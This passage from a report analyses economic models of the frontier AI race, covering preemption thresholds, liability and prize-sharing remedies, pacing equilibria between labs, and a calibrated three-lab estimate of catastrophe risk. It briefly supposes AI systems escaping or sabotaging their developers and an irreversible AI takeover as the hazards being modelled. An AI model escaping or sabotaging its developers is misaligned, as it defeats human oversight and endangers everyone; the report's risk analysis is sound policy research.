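Whether the shared loss cancels out depends on what happens to a player who waits. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect peace, worth 0. The threshold for striking is then (I + qD)/(1 − q), which rises with D. In the example it is 26.25, the same as the survival threshold. The entire difference between deterrence and the suicide region therefore comes from the assumption that, in the AI race, a player who declines to deploy will see its rival deploy at the same moment with an equally unsafe system.

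Suppose instead that the rival would deploy only with probability b, and that otherwise nobody would. The follower's expected loss falls to bqD, and the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − b)qD)/(1 − q). At b = 100% it is 1.25, as before. At 90% it is 3.75, at 50% it is 13.75, and at 0% it is 26.25. (The calculations with b are not in the paper.) A 10% chance that the rival will hold back therefore triples the threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If they are right, b is lower for a player who holds back than rivals' behavior during a race would suggest.

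The point is clearer with all four combinations of choices. These are one player's payoffs when the AI is worth 10 and D is 100, if each player has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 0 | −20 |
| **Player deploys** | −13 | −16.5 |

This is a coordination game. Against a rival who deploys, deploying is better, as the cancellation argument implies. Against a rival who waits, waiting is better by 13. A player should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 21% likely to do the same, and if D is 200, the figure drops to 10%. The same structure holds throughout the suicide region. The prisoner's dilemma begins only above the survival threshold, when the AI is worth between 26.25 and 51.25. So the widening of the region has a more hopeful reading than the one in the paper: a worse catastrophe enlarges the range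 of prizes for which mutual restraint could be stable, and reduces the trust it needs. (The paper does not set out the game in this form.)

Tan replies that the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins, whereas here the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. The prize also tends to grow. Once V reaches 26.25, deploying is the better choice even against a patient rival, so a player that expects its rival to deploy at 26 would like to deploy at 25. The rival, expecting that, would like to deploy at 24, and so on down to 1.25. Economists have long used this kind of unravelling to explain why firms adopt new technologies too early.

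This is a serious argument, but the paper doesn't work it through. Its thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, and it leaves the value of waiting to future research. In its model, waiting also makes the AI safer, because the chance of failure falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research. If the risk is 20% now, 25% more research time would reduce it to 13.4%. If a player knows that its rival would take that extra time, leading now adds 6.6 percentage points to the risk, and the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 9.5, or to 17.8 if D is 200. The size of the catastrophe then affects the decision again, even though the player who waits is certain to lose the race.

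What counts, then, is how much a player's own choice changes the total risk. If the risk is q₁ when the player leads and q₂ when it waits and loses, leading is better when

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂) > u(l)/u(h).

This is the earlier rule for choosing between two risky paths, with losing in place of restraint, and its right-hand side is 1 − e. If leading raises the risk from 10% to 20%, the left-hand side is 0.89. A linear racer, whose right-hand side is 0.09, still leads, and so does a logarithmic one, at 0.5. A racer with γ = 2 has a right-hand side of 0.91 and waits. Concave utility therefore starts to restrain racers again once their choice affects the risk. When the risk is already high, a small increase is enough, because going from 80% to 82% cuts the chance of survival by a tenth, nearly as much in proportion as going from 10% to 20%.

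This explains most of Tan's disagreement with Roussel and colleagues. In their model, pausing alone against an evenly matched rival lowers the overall risk by three percentage points, so a large enough loss makes pausing the better choice. Waiting also affects the risk in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, because states learn how to make the technology safer.

### The saviour premium

Tan does consider players whose AIs are not equally safe, but only when each believes that its own is safer. Let p be the chance that a player's own AI is safe and p′ the chance that its rival's is. If the follower gets no share, leading beats following by

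pV − I + D(p − p′).

The last term is the "saviour premium", the value of keeping a less careful rival from deploying first. Here D has the opposite effect, so a worse catastrophe makes deployment more attractive. If D is 100, a player who rates its own AI 80% safe and its rival's 79% would accept the deployment cost of 1 even for a worthless system, because the one-percentage-point difference in safety is also worth 1. If it rates the rival's AI 75% safe, it would deploy even an AI with a value of −5.

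Two rivals can both reason this way, but they cannot both be right. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have each justified moving fast partly by pointing to the danger of leaving AI to someone else.

If the rival's AI would be safer, because the rival is more careful or would take longer, p − p′ in the same formula is negative and the premium becomes a penalty. In the case of the rival who spends a quarter longer on safety research, p is 80% and p′ is 86.6%.

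Would-be saviours also tend to leave out the chance that the rival won't deploy. Take the player who rates its own AI 80% safe and the rival's 75%. If the rival is only 50% likely to deploy, waiting carries a 12.5% risk of catastrophe and leading carries 20%. The supposedly safer player adds 7.5 percentage points of risk by going first, and should do so only if the AI is worth more than about 10.6. (This extension is not in the paper either.)

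Tan expects a limited AI disaster to slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. Some people hope that such a "warning shot" would frighten everyone into slowing down. In the model, however, a disaster that only convinced the players that D was larger would not move the preemption threshold, and it would increase any saviour premium. But a disaster could also change what each side expects the other to do. If b fell from 100% to 50%, the threshold would rise elevenfold.

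### A disaster that strikes only the winner

If a disaster ruined only the winner, the follower in Tan's model would lose nothing, and the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 26.25. That increase shows how much restraint sharing the loss removes.

The no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues allows a fuller comparison, because its teams choose how safe to be. When the disaster is shared, equilibrium safety is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose instead that losing teams always receive 1 − e, even if the winner's AI fails. Winning is worth s and losing is worth 1 − e, so each extra chance of winning is worth s − (1 − e). A team that cuts safety by ε still gains ε/μ in its chance of winning and still loses ε/n from the added danger. The two balance when

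s = μ/n + 1 − e,

again up to a maximum of 1. (This variant and the numbers below are not in the 2013 paper.)

For two logarithmic teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, safety is 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 when only the winner suffers the disaster, so the risk of disaster is 37.5%. When everyone suffers it, safety is 0.25 and the risk is 75%. Linear teams run a high risk in both cases, 78% when only the winner suffers and 86% when everyone does. Teams with γ = 2 choose complete safety in both cases.

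In the winner-only version, the losers escape the disaster, so no team would let its safety fall below 1 − e. Below that level, it would be better off letting someone else win. With ten logarithmic teams, the risk rises only to 47.5%. When the disaster is shared, a reckless winner ruins the losers too, so losing becomes less attractive as safety falls. Winning also becomes less valuable, and the gap between the two shrinks but never closes. With ten teams, the risk reaches 95%. The safe teams in the supplement by Han and colleagues lost their protection in the same way.

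### Making the leader pay

Tan proposes to restore the deterrent by giving the leader a loss that the follower does not share. If the leader alone owes a liability P when its AI turns out to be unsafe, the preemption threshold rises to

(I + qP)/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)).

In the example, a liability of 100 raises the threshold to 26.25, and a liability of 200 raises it to 51.25, the social threshold. The liability of 200 follows the paper's "double liability rule". The leader's own loss still cancels, so the liability has to equal the losses of both players, 2D. Even a liability of 10 triples the threshold, to 3.75.

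Nobody could pay 2D, however, if D is the cost of global ruin, and no court would survive to collect it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which presents a model law making developers liable for catastrophes, warns that a single failure could already do more damage than any insurer can absorb. Tan acknowledges the problem and suggests collecting the money in advance. The developer would place it in escrow or in a catastrophe bond and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The same misalignment could cause a minor accident or the end of the world, and the developer cannot tell in advance which, so the deposit should deter both.

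This design needs much less money than the formula implies, though the paper does not mention this. In the formula, the developer pays the liability only if the AI fails, which has a probability of 20%. Under this design, a developer who deploys without a certificate always forfeits the deposit, so a deposit of 40 deters as much as a liability of 200. Even so, 40 is forty times the cost of deployment in the example, and a leader who expects to dominate the world may consider the deposit cheap, as Tan concedes. The scheme also needs a certifier who can tell a safe AGI from an unsafe one.

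Other proposals would draw on money from outside the responsible firm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds as a way to make labs adopt tougher safety standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests possible additions for the worst risks, such as a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government backstops. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the other frontier firms cover any damages the responsible firm could not pay, with riskier firms paying more.

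These schemes might compensate victims, but only a loss that falls on the leader *more* than on the follower discourages anyone from going first. Suppose the leader can pay 50 and its rival must cover another 30. In the formula, P is then the difference, 20, and the threshold is 6.25. Without the rival's contribution it would have been 13.75. A firm would have a reason to become less risky, since it would owe less, but it would also have a new reason not to come second. (The proposal does not discuss this effect.)

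### Paying the follower

The other remedy is to share the prize. As the follower's share S approaches one half, the preemption threshold rises without limit, because being first no longer brings enough extra to cover the cost. The share that raises it to the social threshold is

S* = qD/(I + 2qD).

In the example, this share is 20/41, or 48.8%. All three thresholds then meet at 51.25, and the suicide region disappears. Smaller shares raise the preemption threshold surprisingly little. A quarter of the prize raises it only from 1.25 to 2.5, and 40% raises it to 6.25. Since the leader and follower face the same risk, the region disappears only if the leader's extra share is worth no more than the cost of deployment, which is tiny compared with the prize.

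S* also rises with D, so negotiators who underestimated the catastrophe would set the share too low. Tan recommends erring toward a larger share, because delay does less harm than catastrophe.

The two remedies work much better together. A liability of 20 and a follower's share of 40% would each raise the threshold to 6.25 on their own, but in combination they raise it to 31.25, because sharing shrinks the advantage that has to pay for the liability. (The combined formula follows from the paper's, but the example is not in it.)

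The leader still has to keep its promise after winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests that pledges should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm fears being the only one bound. That makes it easier to join but doesn't prevent the winner from breaking its promise. A clause that sends the money to charity may not reassure the follower either, since S counts only what the follower values. When the prize is military dominance, it is unclear what handing over 48.8% of it would mean.

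Tan's third suggestion is to verify each side's progress. If monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can safely wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right, and the potential catastrophe affects its decision again. But if monitoring shows that the leader is about to deploy, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system first, so verification would have to be combined with prize-sharing.

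Kapelko objects that all these remedies need an authority able to coerce the racers, and no such authority exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary matchmaker that helps labs share computing power and data, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. As AI becomes safer, the survival threshold falls towards the preemption threshold until the suicide region closes. Kapelko considers it essential that the research not also speed up AI capabilities. Another difficulty, which the paper does not quantify, is how safe AI must become. With D at 100, I at 1 and a tenth of the prize going to the follower, the region closes only when the chance of a safe AI exceeds 99.8%.

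## Racing and pausing over time under a common hazard

In most of the race models so far, each side chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released in September 2026, models two competing firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. It examines when firms that care only about profit would keep AI development at a safe pace without a government or contract forcing them to.

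### The frontier and the safety threshold

Each of the two firms has an AI with some level of capability, and the higher level is the capability frontier. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Development costs nothing, and a paused firm can restart at any time.

Safety research also has a level, called the safety threshold, which advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the hazard is a constant λ, the chance of disaster within time t is 1 − exp(−λt), so a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance over one unit of time. The hazard can also rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

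The danger comes from the most advanced AI that exists, not from the work of building the next one. A pause above the threshold therefore leaves the firms in danger until safety research catches up.

Until a disaster strikes, each firm earns a profit of

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profit grows at rate α − β if both race, but at only g(α − β) if both pace, the paper's term for keeping to the threshold. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

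### Three regions

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold.

| Hazard | Both always race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above 1.0 | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). In the example, profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace, so racing adds 0.5 to growth. The hazard reduces expected profits at rate λ, and pacing is better for both firms once λ is above 0.5. Neither firm then gains by breaking away, because its rival sees this at once and races too, leaving both with the payoff from mutual racing. Below the cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each earns more when both race than when both pace. A firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would if both raced, since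 its rival can at most match its speed.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival will race regardless. A leader that slows from 1 to 0.5 gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 of its own profit growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In return it gets a period without danger, which is worth the sacrifice only if λ is above 1.0. Between the cutoffs, firms want to slow down together but not alone.

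Only a leader can break the pattern of racing. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other sets the frontier and the hazard stays the same. In this case, the shared loss dropped out of Tan's comparison. A leader's own speed determines the hazard, so the shared loss affects its decision to slow down.

Unlike RAND's one-shot game, the example has no prisoner's dilemma, because an instant response removes the advantage of cheating that made restraint unstable there. When pacing fails, it is because both firms earn more by racing.

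The hazards involved are very high, however. If racing firms' profits doubled every year, the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 would correspond to a 29% and a 50% chance of disaster per year. With profits growing at 10% a year, they would be about 5% and 10%. (These conversions are not in the paper.)

More intense rivalry makes pacing easier to sustain. If β were 1.9 instead of 1, most of what each firm gained by racing would come out of the other's profits. The lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, while the upper cutoff would stay at 1.0. Firms in such a market could agree on restraint at almost any level of risk, but they could also keep racing even though neither benefits.

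These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions. If they can also respond to the past, they can sustain pacing between the cutoffs by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. When the firms' profits differ, each must do better by pacing than by racing, so whether pacing holds depends on the firm that gains least from it.

Firms that respond to past behavior can also cooperate in ways that are less safe. If they are patient enough (r + λ < α), both can earn more by taking turns racing ahead than by pacing, although this exposes both to disaster. Firms in this model cooperate to raise profits, so their cooperation improves safety only when profits depend on safety.

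### Why a leader may let its rival catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. A leader close to the threshold nevertheless slows down or pauses until its rival catches up. Both firms then keep to the threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, the leader is exactly at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, which makes its profits 35% higher. The discount rate is 3. The hazard rises with distance from the threshold and reduces the value of racing as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would. The paper calls this constant rate the effective hazard and compares it with the two cutoffs. If the leader races, its expected discounted profits are 0.345 times its current profit flow. If it slows down and its rival joins it in pacing, they are 0.370 times that flow. If the rival instead keeps racing after drawing level, the leader resumes the race and the figure is 0.340.

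The leader therefore loses about 1.5% if an attempt fails and gains about 7% if it succeeds, so it should try if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to join in. (The 0.370 follows from the paper's formulas, but the 17% does not appear in the paper.) The leader needs little trust because it can reverse its decision after losing only its lead and a little time.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader should keep racing if its lead is above 0.29, the point at which its profits are about 2.4 times its rival's. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives the opposite result, because a leader that is far enough ahead will probably win even if it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a lead is worth only the profits it earns while it lasts, and pausing gives up the lead.

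It can also be too late for firms to benefit from pausing. If two level firms face the same hazard of 0.9 and are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, they do better to race forever than to wait for safety research, because by waiting they would give up growth while the danger continued. (This result and the 0.29 follow from the paper's formulas.) When the hazard is rising, a leader sometimes races a little further before it pauses.

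A rival's fear of disaster gives a firm some protection even when it falls behind. Suppose two equally advanced firms are at the threshold and one pauses. The other now controls the frontier and has a reason to be careful, since a disaster would end its own profits too. The paused firm benefits from this care without having to trust its rival's goodwill, and can count on earning more than it would if both raced. Its rival could have paused earlier, relying on this better outcome, and repeating the argument raises the minimum that each firm can expect.

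No equilibrium can give a firm less than this minimum. A path with a high enough chance of disaster would give it less, so the chance of disaster in equilibrium is limited. The paper uses this to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The result assumes that r is above α, that safety advances at more than half of racing speed, and that the firms start level at the threshold.

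### Adding curvature

The firms in the paper are risk-neutral. Suppose instead that they value each moment's profit with the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, with γ below 1, and that disaster leaves them with zero profit and zero utility. Raising the profit formula to the power 1 − γ multiplies both α and β by 1 − γ. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs shrink in the same proportion:

lower cutoff = (1 − γ)(1 − g)(α − β), upper cutoff = (1 − γ)(1 − g)α.

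This extension and its numbers are the report's own. With γ at 0.5, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.4, firms with γ at 0.5 can sustain pacing, but risk-neutral firms cannot. At 0.6, risk-neutral firms might still get stuck racing, but permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium for firms with γ at 0.5. If racing doubled profits every year, these lower cutoffs would correspond to annual chances of disaster of 16% and 29%.

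Curvature helps here because racing raises the chance of ruin, whereas in Tan's model that chance was the same for the leader and the follower.

As γ approaches 1, both cutoffs fall to zero, so firms would accept almost no hazard for growth. For γ of 1 or more, an analyst would have to assume that disaster leaves a small positive profit, as in the earlier worked example, and the cutoffs would no longer be constant. With logarithmic utility, they would fall as the firms grew richer.

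If the hazard rises with distance, curvature also has a small effect in the other direction. Future profits grow less in utility terms, so the greater dangers later in a race matter less. In the leader example, setting γ to 0.5 lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.81, which is still far above the new upper cutoff of 0.5.

### Faster safety research and impatient firms

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, mainly because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the constant hazard above which pacing is stable falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

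Racing can still survive very fast safety research, as mentioned earlier. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily above the threshold, faster safety research also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where racing is less dangerous. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance when g is 0.5. As g approaches 1, this limit falls only to 4. (Both numbers come from the paper's formulas.)

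When the hazard is constant, a firm's impatience doesn't affect its choice between racing and pacing, because the discount rate reduces the value of both alike. When the hazard rises over time, an impatient firm has less reason to pace, because it gives little weight to the greater danger that comes later. In the leader example, raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 would lower the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.47, which is too low to make pacing the better choice.

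### Hidden internal models

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so the paper adds a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only at deployment, which is also when it starts to earn profit and create risk.

A firm can now race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts to race too, the cheat has a lead that the rival can never close, and it earns higher profits until disaster strikes. A longer delay gives the cheat a larger lead. If the delay is too long, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because each firm would gain by cheating even though both would earn more if both paced.

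The table shows the longest delay at which pacing survives in the example, with a discount rate of 3. The last column expresses the delay as the amount by which profits would grow if both firms raced for that long. (The paper gives the formula but not these values.)

| Constant hazard | Longest delay | Profit growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
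| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1.0 or more | no limit | no limit |

At a hazard of 0.6, firms can sustain a mutual pause only if secrecy is very brief. Above 1.0, the length of secrecy doesn't matter, because a firm wouldn't run ahead of the threshold even if nobody ever found out. Patience also helps firms sustain a pause. At a hazard of 0.75, reducing the discount rate from 3 to 2 extends the longest delay at which they can do so from 0.27 to 0.43. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every delay and hazard in this version, because the firms start level and so neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

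The assumption that an AI system is harmless until deployment is doubtful. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relays an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their strongest internal systems are safe to release, and that some of the debate is about keeping future systems for internal use only. A system that can escape or sabotage its developer is dangerous before any customer uses it. If the hazard began at development, secret racing would be less tempting than in the model of the race, because the danger would arrive before the extra profit. But a rival would then already be exposed to the danger without any warning.

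In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never start again, better monitoring has more complicated effects. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the point at which it is no longer worth the risk to keep advancing against a rival that has stopped. If detection is delayed, each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. With very slow detection, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. And if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, slightly faster detection can do harm. It shortens the wait for confirmation, which makes waiting more attractive and can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Detection has to be faster still to restore that equilibrium.

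Stopping first is risky in that model because a side that stops cannot resume. A pacing agreement that lets each side resume if the other cheats may therefore be easier to reach than a permanent halt.

### The 2026 proposals

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* responds to a public debate. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

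The model supports the first step most directly. Fudenberg and Koh themselves argue that evaluators inside a company could shorten the time before rivals learn of its progress. This works only if the evaluators tell rivals promptly when the company speeds up. Anthropic has committed to the step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to Huamani and Chan.

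People disagree about whether companies could pace without the other two steps. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily instead of waiting for the government. In the model, they could do so without a contract if the hazard is above the lower cutoff and each company can see what the other is doing. But between the cutoffs they would also need a reason to expect pacing instead of racing, and the obvious way to create one is to talk to each other. An antitrust lawsuit filed that month accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

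Amodei's main worry about slowing down is China. If Chinese developers keep racing, he writes, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In the model, a leader that paces at speed g uses up its lead at a rate of 1 − g, so a six-month lead would last a year at half speed. (This calculation is not in either source.) Once the lead is gone, the leader has to resume racing unless the follower has started to pace or the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

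The lead might last longer if the follower depends on the leader. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. In the extreme case, where the follower can advance only as fast as the leader, the leader would lose only (1 − g)(α − β) by slowing down. The two cutoffs would then be the same, and the leader could pace alone whenever joint pacing was worthwhile.

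Amodei also wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development. In the model, this acceleration makes restraint harder. The paper fixes racing speed at 1, but if the example is extended by doubling that speed while safety research advances as before, both cutoffs triple, to 1.5 and 3.0, because a company that kept to a safe pace would give up far more growth. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would reverse the effect. It would cap what a company could gain by cheating, which could make the remaining voluntary restraint easier to sustain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists such a limit among the five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

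Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of staying at the frontier to show that responsible development can succeed. He argues that this encourages others to race and that a company could set the same example from second place. His objection is partly consistent with the model, in which only the most advanced system creates danger, so a company that stays slightly behind the leader adds nothing to the hazard.

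### Limits of the model

The model has only two firms. With more, each firm would have to watch all the others, and a leader that slowed down would have to consider every rival close enough to overtake it. The paper does not work out how the cutoffs would change.

Nobody in the model controls the progress of safety research either, although real developers decide how much to spend on it. If a pause also slowed safety research, as some supporters of racing argue, the threshold would take longer to catch up and waiting would be less attractive. If the firms could use the extra time to work on safety, pausing would be worth more than the model implies.

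The firms also ignore every loss except their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. Neither paper compares these firms with Jones's planner, but a rough comparison shows how large the difference could be. If racing brings 10% growth a year and pacing 5%, two firms prefer racing at any hazard below 5% a year. Jones's planner, who values a year of life at six years of consumption, would accept a hazard of at most 5%/6, or about 0.8%, for the same increase in consumption growth. At a hazard between 0.8% and 5%, both firms would prefer to race, so even perfect monitoring would not slow them down.

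Finally, because the race never ends, a firm that lets its rival catch up loses some profit but is never shut out permanently. If the first firm to reach superintelligence could shut its rival out permanently, a leader would risk far more by pausing near the end, and the rival's threat to resume racing might come too late to deter the leader from cheating.

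## How much risk racing adds in a calibrated model of three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, calculates how much risk competition adds when labs share a hazard and race for a prize for commercial leadership. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no final prize. In the main case of Gan's model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same research effort for all three, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%.

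### An assumed race

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, give a worked example in which outside assessors examine three US companies. The assessors estimate that going at full speed from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Both numbers are assumed for the example. If the government capped the risk each company could run, the chance of takeover would fall to around 40%.

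Lifland and colleagues give these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about the speed and the difficulty of alignment. They call the capped risk, about 1% a month for each company, "enormously high". For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

Gan takes all these figures from the example and also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. Gan then sets the strength of competition to whatever level makes labs choose that half. The model can therefore show how far different rules and incentives would change the outcome of a race this fast and this dangerous, but not whether a real race would be like that. The lower starting risk of 25% comes from a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

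### A lab's payoff

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The lab's payoff is

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + wΠ).

The first factor is the chance that everyone survives, exp(−H), where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, the total danger from all three labs' AI over time. The chance of catastrophe, q, is 1 − exp(−H), so a q of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. Unlike in the 2013 model, a losing lab's AI is as dangerous as the winner's, and a catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing.

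The second factor discounts the payoff at a rate r of 0.25% a month over the T months the lab takes to finish. The third factor is the lab's expected stake, B + wΠ, where B is the value of any surviving lab, Π is the extra amount the winner gets, and w is the lab's chance of winning. Gan sets Π at three times B, so the winner gets four times as much as a loser, and each lab in an even three-way race has an expected stake of 2B.

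Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), where κ measures how strongly the contest depends on speed. At the fitted κ of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

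### One more month of delay

Delay gives safety research more time before AI reaches each level of capability, but it also exposes the labs to each level for longer. The paper defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in H from one more month of delay. If all three racing labs took a month longer, the extra safety knowledge would cut H by about 0.11 and the longer exposure would add back about 0.03, so V is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. The catastrophe probability would fall from 75% to about 73%.

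Under a common rule, all the labs finish a month later and the prize still goes to one of them. Waiting costs them only the discount rate, so they accept another month if

V ≥ r.

The same month of delay is much less attractive to a racing lab. Its own AI accounts for a third of the industry's danger, so slowing down alone lowers H by only a third of 8.3%, or about 2.75%. The lab loses 0.25% to discounting. Its chance of winning also falls by 1.67 percentage points, which takes 0.05B, or 2.5%, off the 2B it expected. Together these losses come to 2.75%, which equals the gain, so the lab slows down no further.

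The same month would also raise each rival's expected value by 2.75%, but the lab doesn't count that gain, which the paper calls the hazard externality. The danger from the rivals' own AI doesn't give the lab a reason to slow down either, because it reduces the lab's payoff by the same proportion whatever speed the lab chooses. That part of the shared loss cancels, as it did in Tan's comparison of leading and following.

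Multiplying the lab's gain and loss by the number of labs, N, gives the general condition for accepting another month in a race:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half in this case. (This is not Polborn's π.) The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. For three labs it is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

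### The race and the common rule

The table gives the outcome for each hurdle. In the second row, the labs still compete for the prize, but each counts the harm its AI could do to its rivals as well as to itself. In the third row, the labs ignore the harm to their rivals, but speed no longer affects who wins.

| | Hurdle | Research share | Months | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
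| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest over speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule is almost a halt. It works in the model because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months the labs have nearly 3,000 times as much as they began with, and even 0.06% of that is more than their original total. Meanwhile, safety research continues at a steady rate, and each year of it removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage.

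That rate is an optimistic assumption. Gan derives it by treating the 40% in the worked example as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. But Lifland and colleagues gave 40% for a system of risk caps, in which outside assessors judge each company's evidence that its AI is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that such a system would not work today because nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. If safety research were a quarter less productive, the racing labs would spend everything they could on capability and run an 89% risk, compared with 7% under the common rule. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on the exact rate, but it does require safety research to be very effective. If safety research had no effect, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would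 not slow the labs down.

A 69-month delay may be politically infeasible for one country. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. If the common rule can delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47%, at a research share of 7.7%. Without using this model, Lifland (2026) similarly concludes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an international agreement.

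A recent proposal resembles the common rule. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish audited figures for how they use their computing power and to move much of it away from capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. In Gan's model, a 15% share would stretch 18 months to about 25 and leave a risk somewhere between 53% and 66%. (The paper doesn't include this case. The range comes from its results for shares of 11% and 25%.)

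### The contest and the externality

The share of the added risk attributed to the prize depends on whether the contest over speed or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule, or 91%. Removing the externality first lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

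The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Competition gives each lab a gain of 2.5% per month saved, and a lab that counts only a third of the harm from its speed behaves as if that gain were 7.5%. Either force alone supports very little research.

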